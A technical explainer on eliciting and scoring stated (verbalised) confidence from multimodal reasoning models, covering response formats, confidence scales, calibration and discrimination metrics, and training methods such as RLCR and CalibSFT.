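# Asking multimodal reasoning models how confident they are: response formats and the measurement of calibration

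## What is a stated confidence, and how is it scored?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. Such models read charts, describe medical images and, as software agents, decide where to click on a screen. Many newer ones are multimodal reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. A stated confidence is a number that the model writes to estimate the chance that its answer is right. Research papers usually call it verbalised confidence.

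A stated confidence matters because someone may act on it. A clinic could accept a model's answer when the confidence is 95% and send the image to a radiologist when it is 60%. This only makes sense if answers given at 95% are right more often than answers given at 60%, and if close to 95% of the answers given at 95% are right.

A multimodal reasoning model might be given a line chart of a museum's monthly visitors, with a gridline every 20,000, and asked how many more people came in June than in March. It writes that the March point sits on the 40,000 line, that the June point lies about halfway between 60,000 and 80,000, and that 70,000 minus 40,000 is 30,000. It answers 30,000 and states a confidence of 90%. The model subtracted correctly but misread the June point. The June figure in the underlying data is 66,000, so the right answer is 26,000.

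Models often misread values in charts. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026), wrong values made up 22.8% of the scored output of GPT-5.1, then a strong OpenAI model, while wrong labels were negligible for every model. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), Khanbayov and Kurban tested three small open models on computer-drawn charts and found at least one misread value in roughly four fifths of the cases. Cases where the model read everything correctly but reasoned to a wrong answer were rare, but the researchers did not validate the follow-up questions they used to separate reading errors from reasoning errors.

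The elicitation is the instruction and procedure used to obtain the stated number. The instruction prescribes a layout for the response, called the response schema, which sets the fields, their order, the delimiters and the permitted values. Some schemas have one field for visual confidence, which covers what the model reports seeing, and another for reasoning confidence, which covers its deductions. In the museum case, these might be 60% for the June point and 99% for the subtraction. A second model, called the judge model, often extracts the answer and the confidence from the response and grades the answer.

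Early work trained models to state their confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 2022 Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a text-only model, to append a probability to each answer. The training target was the model's actual accuracy on groups of similar questions. Much of the later work prompts models for their confidence without this training.

### Token probabilities and repeated samples

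There are other places to look for a model's confidence. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact answer $y$ after the input $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The product is small for long answers, so many researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead.

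Reasoning traces make this estimate unreliable. Once the museum trace contains "70,000 minus 40,000 is 30,000", the model is almost certain to give 30,000 as its final answer, whatever the chart shows. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They compared an ordinary version of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B with its reasoning version on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. They measured how well the answer probability ranked the answers using the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Accuracy was higher in the reasoning version (80.3%, up from 63.6%), but the ratio fell from 0.432 to 0.011.

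They also tried to reverse this loss on a different set of image questions. They prompted the ordinary version to reason, blanked out every mention of the final answer in its trace, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. This raised the ratio from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model reached with no trace. Blanking out an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. So on these questions at least, most of the loss comes from the answer already being in the trace.

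Token probabilities also depend on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on text-only questions, without reasoning traces. They held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The mean token score was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had produced them. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change alone reversed whether the token score or the stated confidence was better calibrated.

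The other common estimate comes from asking repeatedly. Put the museum question to the model ten times, with some randomness in its output, and suppose that seven responses end in 30,000 and three in 26,000. The agreement is the share of the $K$ samples $a_k$ that match the most frequent answer $\hat{a}$, here 0.7:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_k = \hat{a}]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. When answers are whole sentences, we need a way to decide which ones count as the same. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning, then measures how spread out they are across the groups.

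Agreement holds up well when the model reasons before answering. In the MathVista comparison by Welch and colleagues, reasoning raised agreement's rejection ratio from 0.345 to 0.767, while the answer probability's ratio collapsed. Agreement is misleading when the model gives the same wrong answer in most samples, as in the museum example. Khanbayov and Kurban explain this by picturing the sampled answers as a bar chart, where agreement is the height of the tallest bar and correctness depends on which answer that bar represents. They redrew each chart the model was asked about in eight styles, with the data unchanged. Agreement across the redrawn charts told right answers from wrong ones better than agreement across repeated samples of a single chart, presumably because a misreading caused by one picture recurs whenever the model sees that picture.

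Small samples can also overstate agreement. If two answers are equally likely and the model responds twice, the two responses match half the time, so agreement averages 0.75 even though each answer's true share is 0.5.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because a reasoning model generates a whole new trace for each sample. Two studies, neither about images, compared sampling with a single stated confidence. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three text-only reasoning models using AUROC, the chance that a random right answer carries higher confidence than a random wrong one. On science and engineering questions, a single stated number scored 0.738, agreement between two samples 0.666, and agreement among eight 0.755. Combining the stated numbers with agreement scored 0.802 with only two samples. *A Systematic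 Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) also found that combining several samples beats a single stated number in most settings, but that where accuracy is high, a few stray samples can lower the confidence too much.

A single stated number is therefore seldom the best estimate, but it is nearly always available. Companies that sell access to closed models tend to return little besides the text. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked which companies returned token log-probabilities for models released up to March 2026. Anthropic had never returned them for its Claude models. Google returned them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped with 3.0 Pro. OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for none with GPT-5, and for at most five with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in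 some configurations only. Even where the probabilities are available, they can be awkward to use. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), between 65% and 94% of the token-based scores from two language models were above 0.99.

Researchers who study vision-language models face the same limit. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, compared 27 ways of estimating confidence on open models that click on screenshots. For GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they could run only the eight that work from outputs. The ranking of those eight on open models barely predicted their ranking on the closed ones (the average rank correlation was 0.08), so the methods that work best on open models may not work best on closed ones.

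Sampling several answers is still possible on a closed model, but it costs several times as much. Stating a confidence adds a few tokens to a response the user is already paying for, and a reader can understand "90%" without knowing statistics. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give much the same reasons for studying stated confidence in vision-language models in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*

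Terms differ between papers, which can mislead readers. Welch and colleagues use "self-reported confidence" to mean the probability of the token "yes" when they ask the model whether its answer is correct. The model never writes a number, and the method requires token probabilities, which are often unavailable for closed models.

### Calibration and discrimination

A stated confidence can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the stated number matches the share of answers that are right at that number. For example, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the number separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A model that stated 31% for every right answer and 30% for every wrong one would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated.

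Suppose a model answers 100 chart questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 (75%) right. It states 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 20 (50%) right. Over all 100 questions, its average confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 65%.

In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of answers, $c_i$ is the stated confidence in answer $i$ as a fraction between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong.

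**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The groups, or bins, are $B_1, \dots, B_M$, and each counts in proportion to its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of right answers in the bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average stated confidence. Xuan and colleagues use ten bins. In the example, only two bins contain answers, with gaps of 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. This means that confidence is off by 13 percentage points on average. The ECE does not show the direction of the error, so a model that was underconfident by the same amounts would also score 0.13.

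**RMS calibration error** squares the same gaps, averages them and takes the square root:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

For the 100 answers, this is √(0.6 × 0.0225 + 0.4 × 0.01) = √0.0175, or about 0.132. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, scores stated confidence this way, following the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

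Squaring gives large gaps more weight. The ECE and RMS error are close here because the two gaps are similar in size. If 54 of the 60 answers at 90% had been right and only 11 of the 40 at 60%, the first gap would be zero and the second 0.325. The ECE would still be 0.13, but the RMS error would be 0.21. With the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, as *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) notes, so an RMS figure from one paper should not be ranked against an ECE from another.

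**The Brier score** needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, as the museum answer would. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 23.0, and dividing by 100 gives 0.230. More than half of this comes from the 15 wrong answers at 90%.

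*AugMix* (2019), a paper on training image classifiers, decomposes the Brier score into the square of the RMS calibration error plus a term called refinement, the average of accuracy times one minus accuracy at each confidence level. In the example, refinement is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2125, and adding the squared calibration error of 0.0175 gives the same Brier score as before, 0.230. The match is exact because every answer within a bin has the same stated confidence. Miscalibration is only a small part of this Brier score. The rest reflects how often the model is wrong and how poorly its two confidence levels separate correct answers from wrong ones, and changing the numbers attached to those levels would not remove it.

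The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that nobody can expect to improve it by stating anything other than the true chance. Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $c$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $c$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when $c = p$. If the true chance is 75%, the average penalty is 0.1875 for stating 75%, 0.21 for stating 90% and 0.25 for stating 100%. If the penalty were instead the unsquared distance between $c$ and the outcome, it would average 0.375 for stating 75% and only 0.25 for stating 100%, so a model could lower its penalty by exaggerating. The choice of penalty matters most when developers train on the score, because the model will then learn whatever the score rewards.

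**AUROC**, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a random right answer carries higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

The example has $n_1 = 65$ right answers and $n_0 = 35$ wrong ones, which makes 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence (90% against 60%) in 900 pairs and the lower confidence in 300. The other 1,075 pairs, nearly half, are ties because this model uses only two values. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (900 + 537.5) / 2,275, or about 0.63. Random numbers would get 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

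It helps to keep the 100 answers as they are and change only the numbers attached to them.

| Stated confidence | ECE | RMS error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on the 60 answers, 60% on the 40 | 0.13 | 0.132 | 0.230 | 0.63 |
| 75% on the 60, 50% on the 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.213 | 0.63 |
| 99% on the 60, 85% on the 40 | 0.284 | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.63 |
| 65% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |

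AUROC is the same in the first three rows because the answers are ranked in the same order. A model that is right three times in four when it states 99% can therefore score as well on AUROC as a perfectly calibrated one. In the last row, the model states its overall accuracy for every answer. This gives it a perfect ECE and a perfect RMS error, but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

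The Brier score separates all four rows and correctly ranks the second one best. But it gives a slightly better score to the uninformative 65% than to the original numbers, because the small loss from overconfidence outweighs the small gain from telling the two groups apart. A clinic deciding which images to send to the radiologist would prefer the original numbers. The Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% gets 0.048, even though its stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Reports of model confidence should therefore include both a calibration measure and a ranking measure, as Kim and Kang recommend in their checklist.

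### The model, the questions and the elicitation

A model's calibration score depends on much besides the model, as the results of Xuan and colleagues show. They gave several models the same questions from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level problems with images, and asked each to reason step by step and then state an answer and a percentage confidence. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.047, while the same company's GPT-4.1, which does not write a long reasoning trace by default, had an ECE of 0.321. Because the questions and prompt were the same, this difference is due to the models.

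Changing the questions changed the score almost as much. The ECE of o3 was 0.242 on MathVista, five times its ECE on MMMU-Pro, and its accuracy was 50.0%, down from 73.7% on MMMU-Pro. The form of a question can affect ECE even when the content is the same. The open model Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.431 on a set of problems presented as images and 0.200 on the same problems presented as text. The score also depends on how answers are marked. The museum answer of 30,000 is about 15% too high, so it is wrong under the 5% tolerance that Khanbayov and Kurban apply to numeric answers but would be right under a 20% tolerance, with the same stated confidence of 90%.

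The way a model is asked for its confidence can also affect the ECE. Xuan and colleagues tested the same Qwen model on the same image problems, but replaced their single prompt with two rounds. In the first round, they asked the model to describe the image and rate its confidence in the description. The ECE fell from 0.431 to 0.365, but accuracy also rose from 53.7% to 57.0%. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, 3.3 points of extra accuracy would lower its ECE by 0.033 even if its stated confidences stayed the same, so the accuracy gain could account for half of the improvement.

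## What response formats are used, and does the scale change the number?

The most common response formats are labelled lines, tagged fields, JSON objects and lists with a probability for every answer option. The parser, the program that extracts the answer and the confidence number from the text, has different requirements for each format.

### Four ways to lay out a response

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, published 2,500 very hard academic questions, some of them with an image. Models answer in three labelled lines: an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The benchmark's makers adopted this way of asking for confidence from work by Wei and colleagues in 2024. A response to the museum question would look like this:

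```
Explanation: March is on the 40,000 line. June is about halfway
between 60,000 and 80,000, so about 70,000. The difference is 30,000.
Answer: 30,000
Confidence: 90%
```

The 90% is the chance that the grader will accept "30,000". It does not cover the explanation, so an answer reached through two misreadings that cancelled out would still count as a success. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how strict the grader is, since a looser tolerance would make 30,000 a right answer.

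The parser has to find the right line and read a number from it, but the number can be ambiguous. "0.9" after the label could mean 90% or just under 1%. *Humanity's Last Exam* leaves this step to a judge model. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for an integer and uses a fixed rule, which takes the integer after the last "Confidence:" marker and divides it by 100. Asking for an integer helps, since about 8% of responses in Dai and Wang's pilot runs (*Beyond 0–100*, 2026) contained a fraction or a range such as "85–90" when the prompt did not require an integer.

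Tagged fields suit models that write long reasoning traces. The model reasons freely, then puts its answer between one pair of tags and its confidence between another. Xuan and colleagues used free reasoning followed by marked fields for image questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the same arrangement for text-only questions and required confidence to two decimal places, so the museum response would end with 30,000 in the answer field and 0.90 in the confidence field. The confidence number refers to the same event as before. The parser can ignore the trace, which is useful when the trace contains many other numbers, such as values read from a chart's gridlines. But if the model runs out of tokens while it is still reasoning, it never writes the tags.

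JSON is a text format in which every value follows a quoted field name, so ordinary software can read it. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked text-only questions this way. Their template for true-or-false questions has fields for reasoning, the answer and a confidence from 0.0 to 1.0. Some of their templates also tell the model, inside the reasoning field, to consider how confident it should be. A developer can give that self-assessment a field of its own:

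```
{
  "reasoning": "March 40,000, June about 70,000, difference 30,000.",
  "answer": "30,000",
  "confidence_analysis": "June falls between two gridlines, so my
    reading could be off by several thousand.",
  "confidence": 0.90
}
```

The model identifies the step that went wrong in its analysis, yet still reports a confidence of 0.90. The schema requires both fields but doesn't specify how one should follow from the other. JSON is also harder to parse reliably than labelled lines, because a single missing bracket can make the whole response unreadable. The parser should accept both 0.90 and "0.90", since models sometimes put the number in quotation marks.

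The last layout needs a list of possible answers. Suppose the museum question were multiple choice:

```
Answer: C
A (22,000): 0.03
B (26,000): 0.25
C (30,000): 0.70
D (34,000): 0.02
```

In this format, each number is the probability that a different option is correct, and exactly one option can be correct. The response shows which option the model considers second most likely, which a single number can't do. With four options, the highest number can't sensibly be lower than 25%, because a model that knows nothing should give each option 25%.

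The parser needs all four numbers, and they should add up to 1. When they did not, Michael and colleagues divided each by the total, which can change the confidence a lot. If a model writes 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the total is 1.5 and the 0.9 becomes 0.6. They dropped responses that gave zero to every option.

It can also be unclear which option the model has chosen. Michael and colleagues graded the option with the highest probability, even though their template has a separate answer field. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which compares exam-marking schemes on text-only questions, tested whether models that rate every option give the highest probability to the one they pick when asked only for an answer. Smaller models and models without a reasoning step were generally less consistent.

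That paper scores the whole list with a version of the Brier score that compares every option's probability with the truth. For the museum response, where B is correct, the squared differences add up to about 1.05. The two-outcome Brier score used earlier would square only the 0.70 on the wrong answer, giving 0.49, so the two versions shouldn't share a table column.

### The same belief on different scales

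Suppose a model's true chance of being right is 85%, and it reports this as accurately as the scale allows.

| Scale | What the model writes | Value used for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage, 0% to 100% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Decimal with two places | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Integer, 0 to 20 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Integer, 0 to 10 | 8 or 9 | 0.80 or 0.90 |
| Single digit, 0 to 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Low, medium or high | high | 0.75 |

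The last two rows use the conversions of Wang and colleagues, who divide digits by nine and count the three words as 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. These conversions affect the calibration score. Their prompt describes 9 as very high confidence, but the conversion treats a 9 as complete certainty. A model that answers "high" every time and is always right gets an ECE of 0.25, because the highest value on the word scale is 0.75.

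Confidence words can have a more definite meaning if each one is tied to a score. One scheme in *Check The Scoreboard* gives low confidence 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, medium 2 or −2, and high 3 or −6. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected points are $p$ for low, $4p-2$ for medium and $9p-6$ for high. Low is therefore the best choice below 67%, medium from 67% to 80%, and high above 80%. Wang and colleagues used a lower threshold for "high", training their models to say it from 67% upwards.

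One technical advantage of a 0–9 scale is that each answer is a single token, so anyone who can see the model's token probabilities gets the whole distribution over answers in one step. Suppose that after "Confidence:" the model gives 60% to "9", 30% to "8" and 10% to "6". The average is 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.4, or 0.93 after dividing by nine. The written digit would most likely be 9, which hides the 40% probability on lower digits.

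A percentage often takes several steps. Some models split 95 into the tokens "9" and "5". At the first step, the probability of "9" covers 9 itself and everything from 90 to 99, while "1" might be the start of 1%, 15% or 100%. The model computes probabilities for the second digit only after it has committed to the first:

$$P(95) = P(\text{first digit } 9) \times P(\text{second digit } 5 \mid \text{first digit } 9)$$

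Some models write a number one digit at a time. If such a model gives "9" a probability of 70% and then gives "5" a probability of 80%, it writes 95 with a probability of 56%. The response does not show what would have followed an "8". To learn that, a researcher has to feed the other first digits back into the model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) takes the model's probability for every string from "0%" to "100%". Other models treat numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, so one step is enough, provided the company that runs the model returns probabilities for all the likely values.

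Most users of closed models see only the written number. A percentage scale should be better for them because it has 101 values instead of ten.

### Rounding and bunching

Models use few of the 101 values on a 0–100 scale. Dai and Wang gave text-only questions to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for confidence as an integer on this scale. Each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and its three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini answered 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. The entropy of the numbers, a measure of how varied they are, was between 0.95 and 1.88 bits, which is about as much information as a scale with two to four equally used values would carry.

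Rounding alone does little harm. Rounding to the nearest five points moves a number by at most 2.5 points, which adds at most 0.0006 to the expected Brier score, and rounding to the 0–9 scale adds at most about 0.003. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove a related result about training. Under mild assumptions, a model trained with a well-designed reward does best on a coarse scale by writing one of the two permitted values on either side of its true chance of being right. A model with a 61% chance should then write 60, so a coarse scale gives it no reason to write 95.

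The problem is that many answers get the same stated confidence. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 on 42% of the questions. If a user can check only a fixed share of the answers, and the cut-off falls among those rated 95, the stated confidence does not help the user choose which of them to check. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer rated 95 is also a tie, which moves the AUROC towards 0.5.

Some models round less than others. Michael and colleagues asked eleven models to guess the age at which a person would die and to state the chance that the guess was correct to within a given number of years. The six chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their responses, and the five reasoning models did so in 61%. But the share among the reasoning models ranged from 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.

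A model may give finer numbers without assessing its own confidence more finely. The correct probabilities for this task can be calculated from public life tables, and a judge model found strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific figures from them in 71% of its responses, so it may have calculated the number. When the researchers showed the same model a finished answer and asked only for its confidence, with no reasoning field, all of its numbers were multiples of 5%.

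The layout may also affect how often models give round numbers. When Gemini gave a probability for every option on science trivia, only 30% of its numbers were multiples of 5%, compared with 74% when it gave a single confidence on true-or-false questions. A model that gives 1% to each of three wrong options has 97% left for the fourth. The questions also differed, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the layout.

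### What happens when only the scale changes?

Dai and Wang tested whether the scale changes the reported confidence by varying the range of permitted integers and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The lowest value always meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty. They rescaled all the answers to a range of 0 to 1. Their main measure was metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the model does the task. A value of 1 means no information is lost.

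The 0–20 scale did best for all seven models in this test. Switching from the 0–100 scale to the 0–20 scale raised efficiency from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for the open model Llama 4 Maverick. It also lowered ECE from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 0–5 scale did worst. Dai and Wang recommend 0–20 as an alternative to percentages.

This advice is tentative, partly because changing the scale also changes which responses the efficiency measure counts as confident. The measure counts a response as confident if its rescaled value is above a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95. On a 0–100 scale, every integer from 91 upwards passes the lower cut-off, but on a 0–10 scale only 10 does, because 9 rescales to exactly 0.9.

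The improvement in ECE from using a 0–20 scale instead of a 0–100 scale depends heavily on how the answers are binned. With ten equal-width bins, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale, on a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. Dai and Wang also computed ECE with bins that each hold the same number of answers, which gave 0.051 and 0.048. For Llama 4 Maverick, the same change in binning reduced the improvement from 0.033 to 0.003. Most of the apparent improvement seems to come from how clustered confidence ratings fall into equal-width bins.

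The accuracy figures are also odd. Dai and Wang report that GPT-5.2 solved 78% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, while Wang and colleagues measured 94% for Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model. If grading or answer extraction sometimes failed, right answers would have counted as wrong, and the models would look more overconfident than they are.

The results for unusual ranges are easier to trust because they are directly visible in the models' numbers. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60 and left the top at 100, the numbers stayed close to the top instead of spreading over the new range. A model that keeps writing 95 gets 0.95 on the usual scale and 0.875 on this one, even though its knowledge is the same. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's numbers were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of responses, depending on the model,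 were clearly outside the permitted range.

Token probabilities are also concentrated on round numbers. On the 0–100 scale, two open models placed over 92% of their leading token probability on multiples of five, which make up about a fifth of the scale. On the 0–20 scale, the share was still 67% to 70%. Dai and Wang attribute this to how often round numbers appear in training data, which is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the data.

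A larger change of format can change which answers look uncertain. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) gave five small Qwen2.5 models the same text-only questions and asked for confidence in three formats: an integer from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. If the formats measured the same thing, they should rank the questions similarly, and the researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 before the experiment. The correlations were 0.13 between integers and labels, −0.07 between integers and passing, and 0.25 between labels and passing.

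The correlation is probably weak mainly because of a ceiling effect. Of the 15,000 integers, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and a measure that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. Larger models might do better, since these had at most 7 billion parameters. The models' responses were also inconsistent. After stating 90 or higher, they passed instead of answering 27% of the time. At a 90% chance of being right, answering earns 0.7 points on average, and passing only makes sense when that chance is below 67%, so at least one of the two responses must misreport the model's chances.

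### Confidence priors

The experiments so far changed only the prompt, not the model. Wang and colleagues studied whether training can remove the bunching, and whether that depends on the scale. They call the distribution of confidence numbers a model writes before this training its confidence prior. To measure it, they sampled ten responses per question from three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) on text-only maths problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and even most wrong answers had high confidence.

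They then trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to each question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. One of the methods they used, RLCR, rewards both accuracy and calibration:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, while a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. The penalty is the Brier score, so a model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

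The difficulty is that the model learns only from numbers it actually writes. Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which the model picks one of a fixed set of values. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that it writes value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The push that training gives to the model's internal score $\eta_i$ for that value is

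$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose the true chance is 40% and the model can write either 95% or 40%. The squared-error penalty averages 0.5425 for writing 95% and 0.24 for writing 40%. The push towards 40% is 0.076 if the model writes it in half of its responses, but 0.003, about 25 times smaller, if it writes it in one response out of a hundred. The penalties are the same in both cases, but the push is smaller in the second because the model rarely writes 40%.

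Training with RLCR and two similar methods seems to have lowered the models' stated confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. During training, ECE fell from around 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. On two sets of maths problems, the RLCR model's accuracy differed by 39 points, but its average confidence differed by only about 10.

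Ordinary training looks better on separate test questions, where RLCR raised the AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824 across eight maths benchmarks. The fall during training may be partly because the procedure discards questions on which all eight responses are right or all are wrong. A narrow prior seems to slow learning more than prevent it.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra stage of training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence stated in each one with a target, which is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and that response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, a right response gets 0.80 and a wrong one 0.30. They then select 349 examples for each of 100 targets, so that low targets appear in training as often as high ones. The model learns to reproduce the confidence in all the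 examples but the reasoning only in the correct ones.

With this preparation, RLCR's ECE on the maths benchmarks fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and its AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863. On eight general reasoning benchmarks, which differed from the training questions, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182 and AUROC rose from 0.694 to 0.713. The averages also improved for the other four reinforcement learning methods, with slightly higher accuracy.

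The researchers repeated the RLCR experiment with four confidence formats. Each cell below gives the result without CalibSFT, then with it. The two decimal formats share one model without CalibSFT, so their first numbers are identical.

| Format | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 0.177 → 0.159 | 0.736 → 0.796 | 0.241 → 0.203 | 0.642 → 0.677 |
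| Digit, 0 to 9 | 0.147 → 0.141 | 0.790 → 0.841 | 0.263 → 0.167 | 0.670 → 0.694 |
| Decimal, steps of 0.05 | 0.141 → 0.121 | 0.818 → 0.861 | 0.328 → 0.193 | 0.687 → 0.712 |
| Decimal, steps of 0.01 | 0.141 → 0.086 | 0.818 → 0.863 | 0.328 → 0.182 | 0.687 → 0.713 |

Finer scales gave better discrimination throughout, but most of the gain came from having more than three levels. Going from steps of 0.05 to steps of 0.01 made almost no difference to AUROC, but it lowered the maths ECE by 0.035. That is more than I would expect from rounding, because rounding to the nearest 0.05 changes a number by at most 0.025. Some of the difference may come from training two separate models.

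Without CalibSFT, the ranking by ECE reverses between the two groups of benchmarks. Decimals do best on maths and worst on general reasoning, where the three words do best. Converting the words to numbers probably explains this. The RLCR model was right on only about 44% of the general questions. At that accuracy, calling every answer "high", which is scored as 0.75, would give an ECE of 0.31, while always writing 0.95 would give 0.51. The words look better calibrated because they don't allow extreme overconfidence, and their AUROC is the lowest in the table.

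### Example values, JSON and images

Numbers in the prompt could also influence the answer. In the prompt used in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, 0 means almost no chance of being correct, 70 means moderately confident and 100 means totally certain. Because 70 is the only example between the extremes, a model might give it more often than it otherwise would. Replacing the 70 with 40 or 90 and keeping everything else the same would test whether the responses change.

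Dai and Wang's experiments come close to this, but they changed the ends of the scale, not an example within it. Lowering the top from 100 to 97 slightly reduced metacognitive efficiency for all six models, which suggests that 100 itself attracts responses. Other researchers avoid the problem by leaving numbers out of the template. Wang and colleagues write "0.xx" where the confidence should go, and Michael and colleagues describe the value in words.

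The effect of JSON is hard to judge from these studies. Michael and colleagues always used JSON, and Dai and Wang always used labelled lines, so neither study compares JSON with free text. Comparing the two studies doesn't help, because the models and most of the questions differ. Some of Michael and colleagues' templates also limit the reasoning to 100 words, which could affect both the answer and the confidence.

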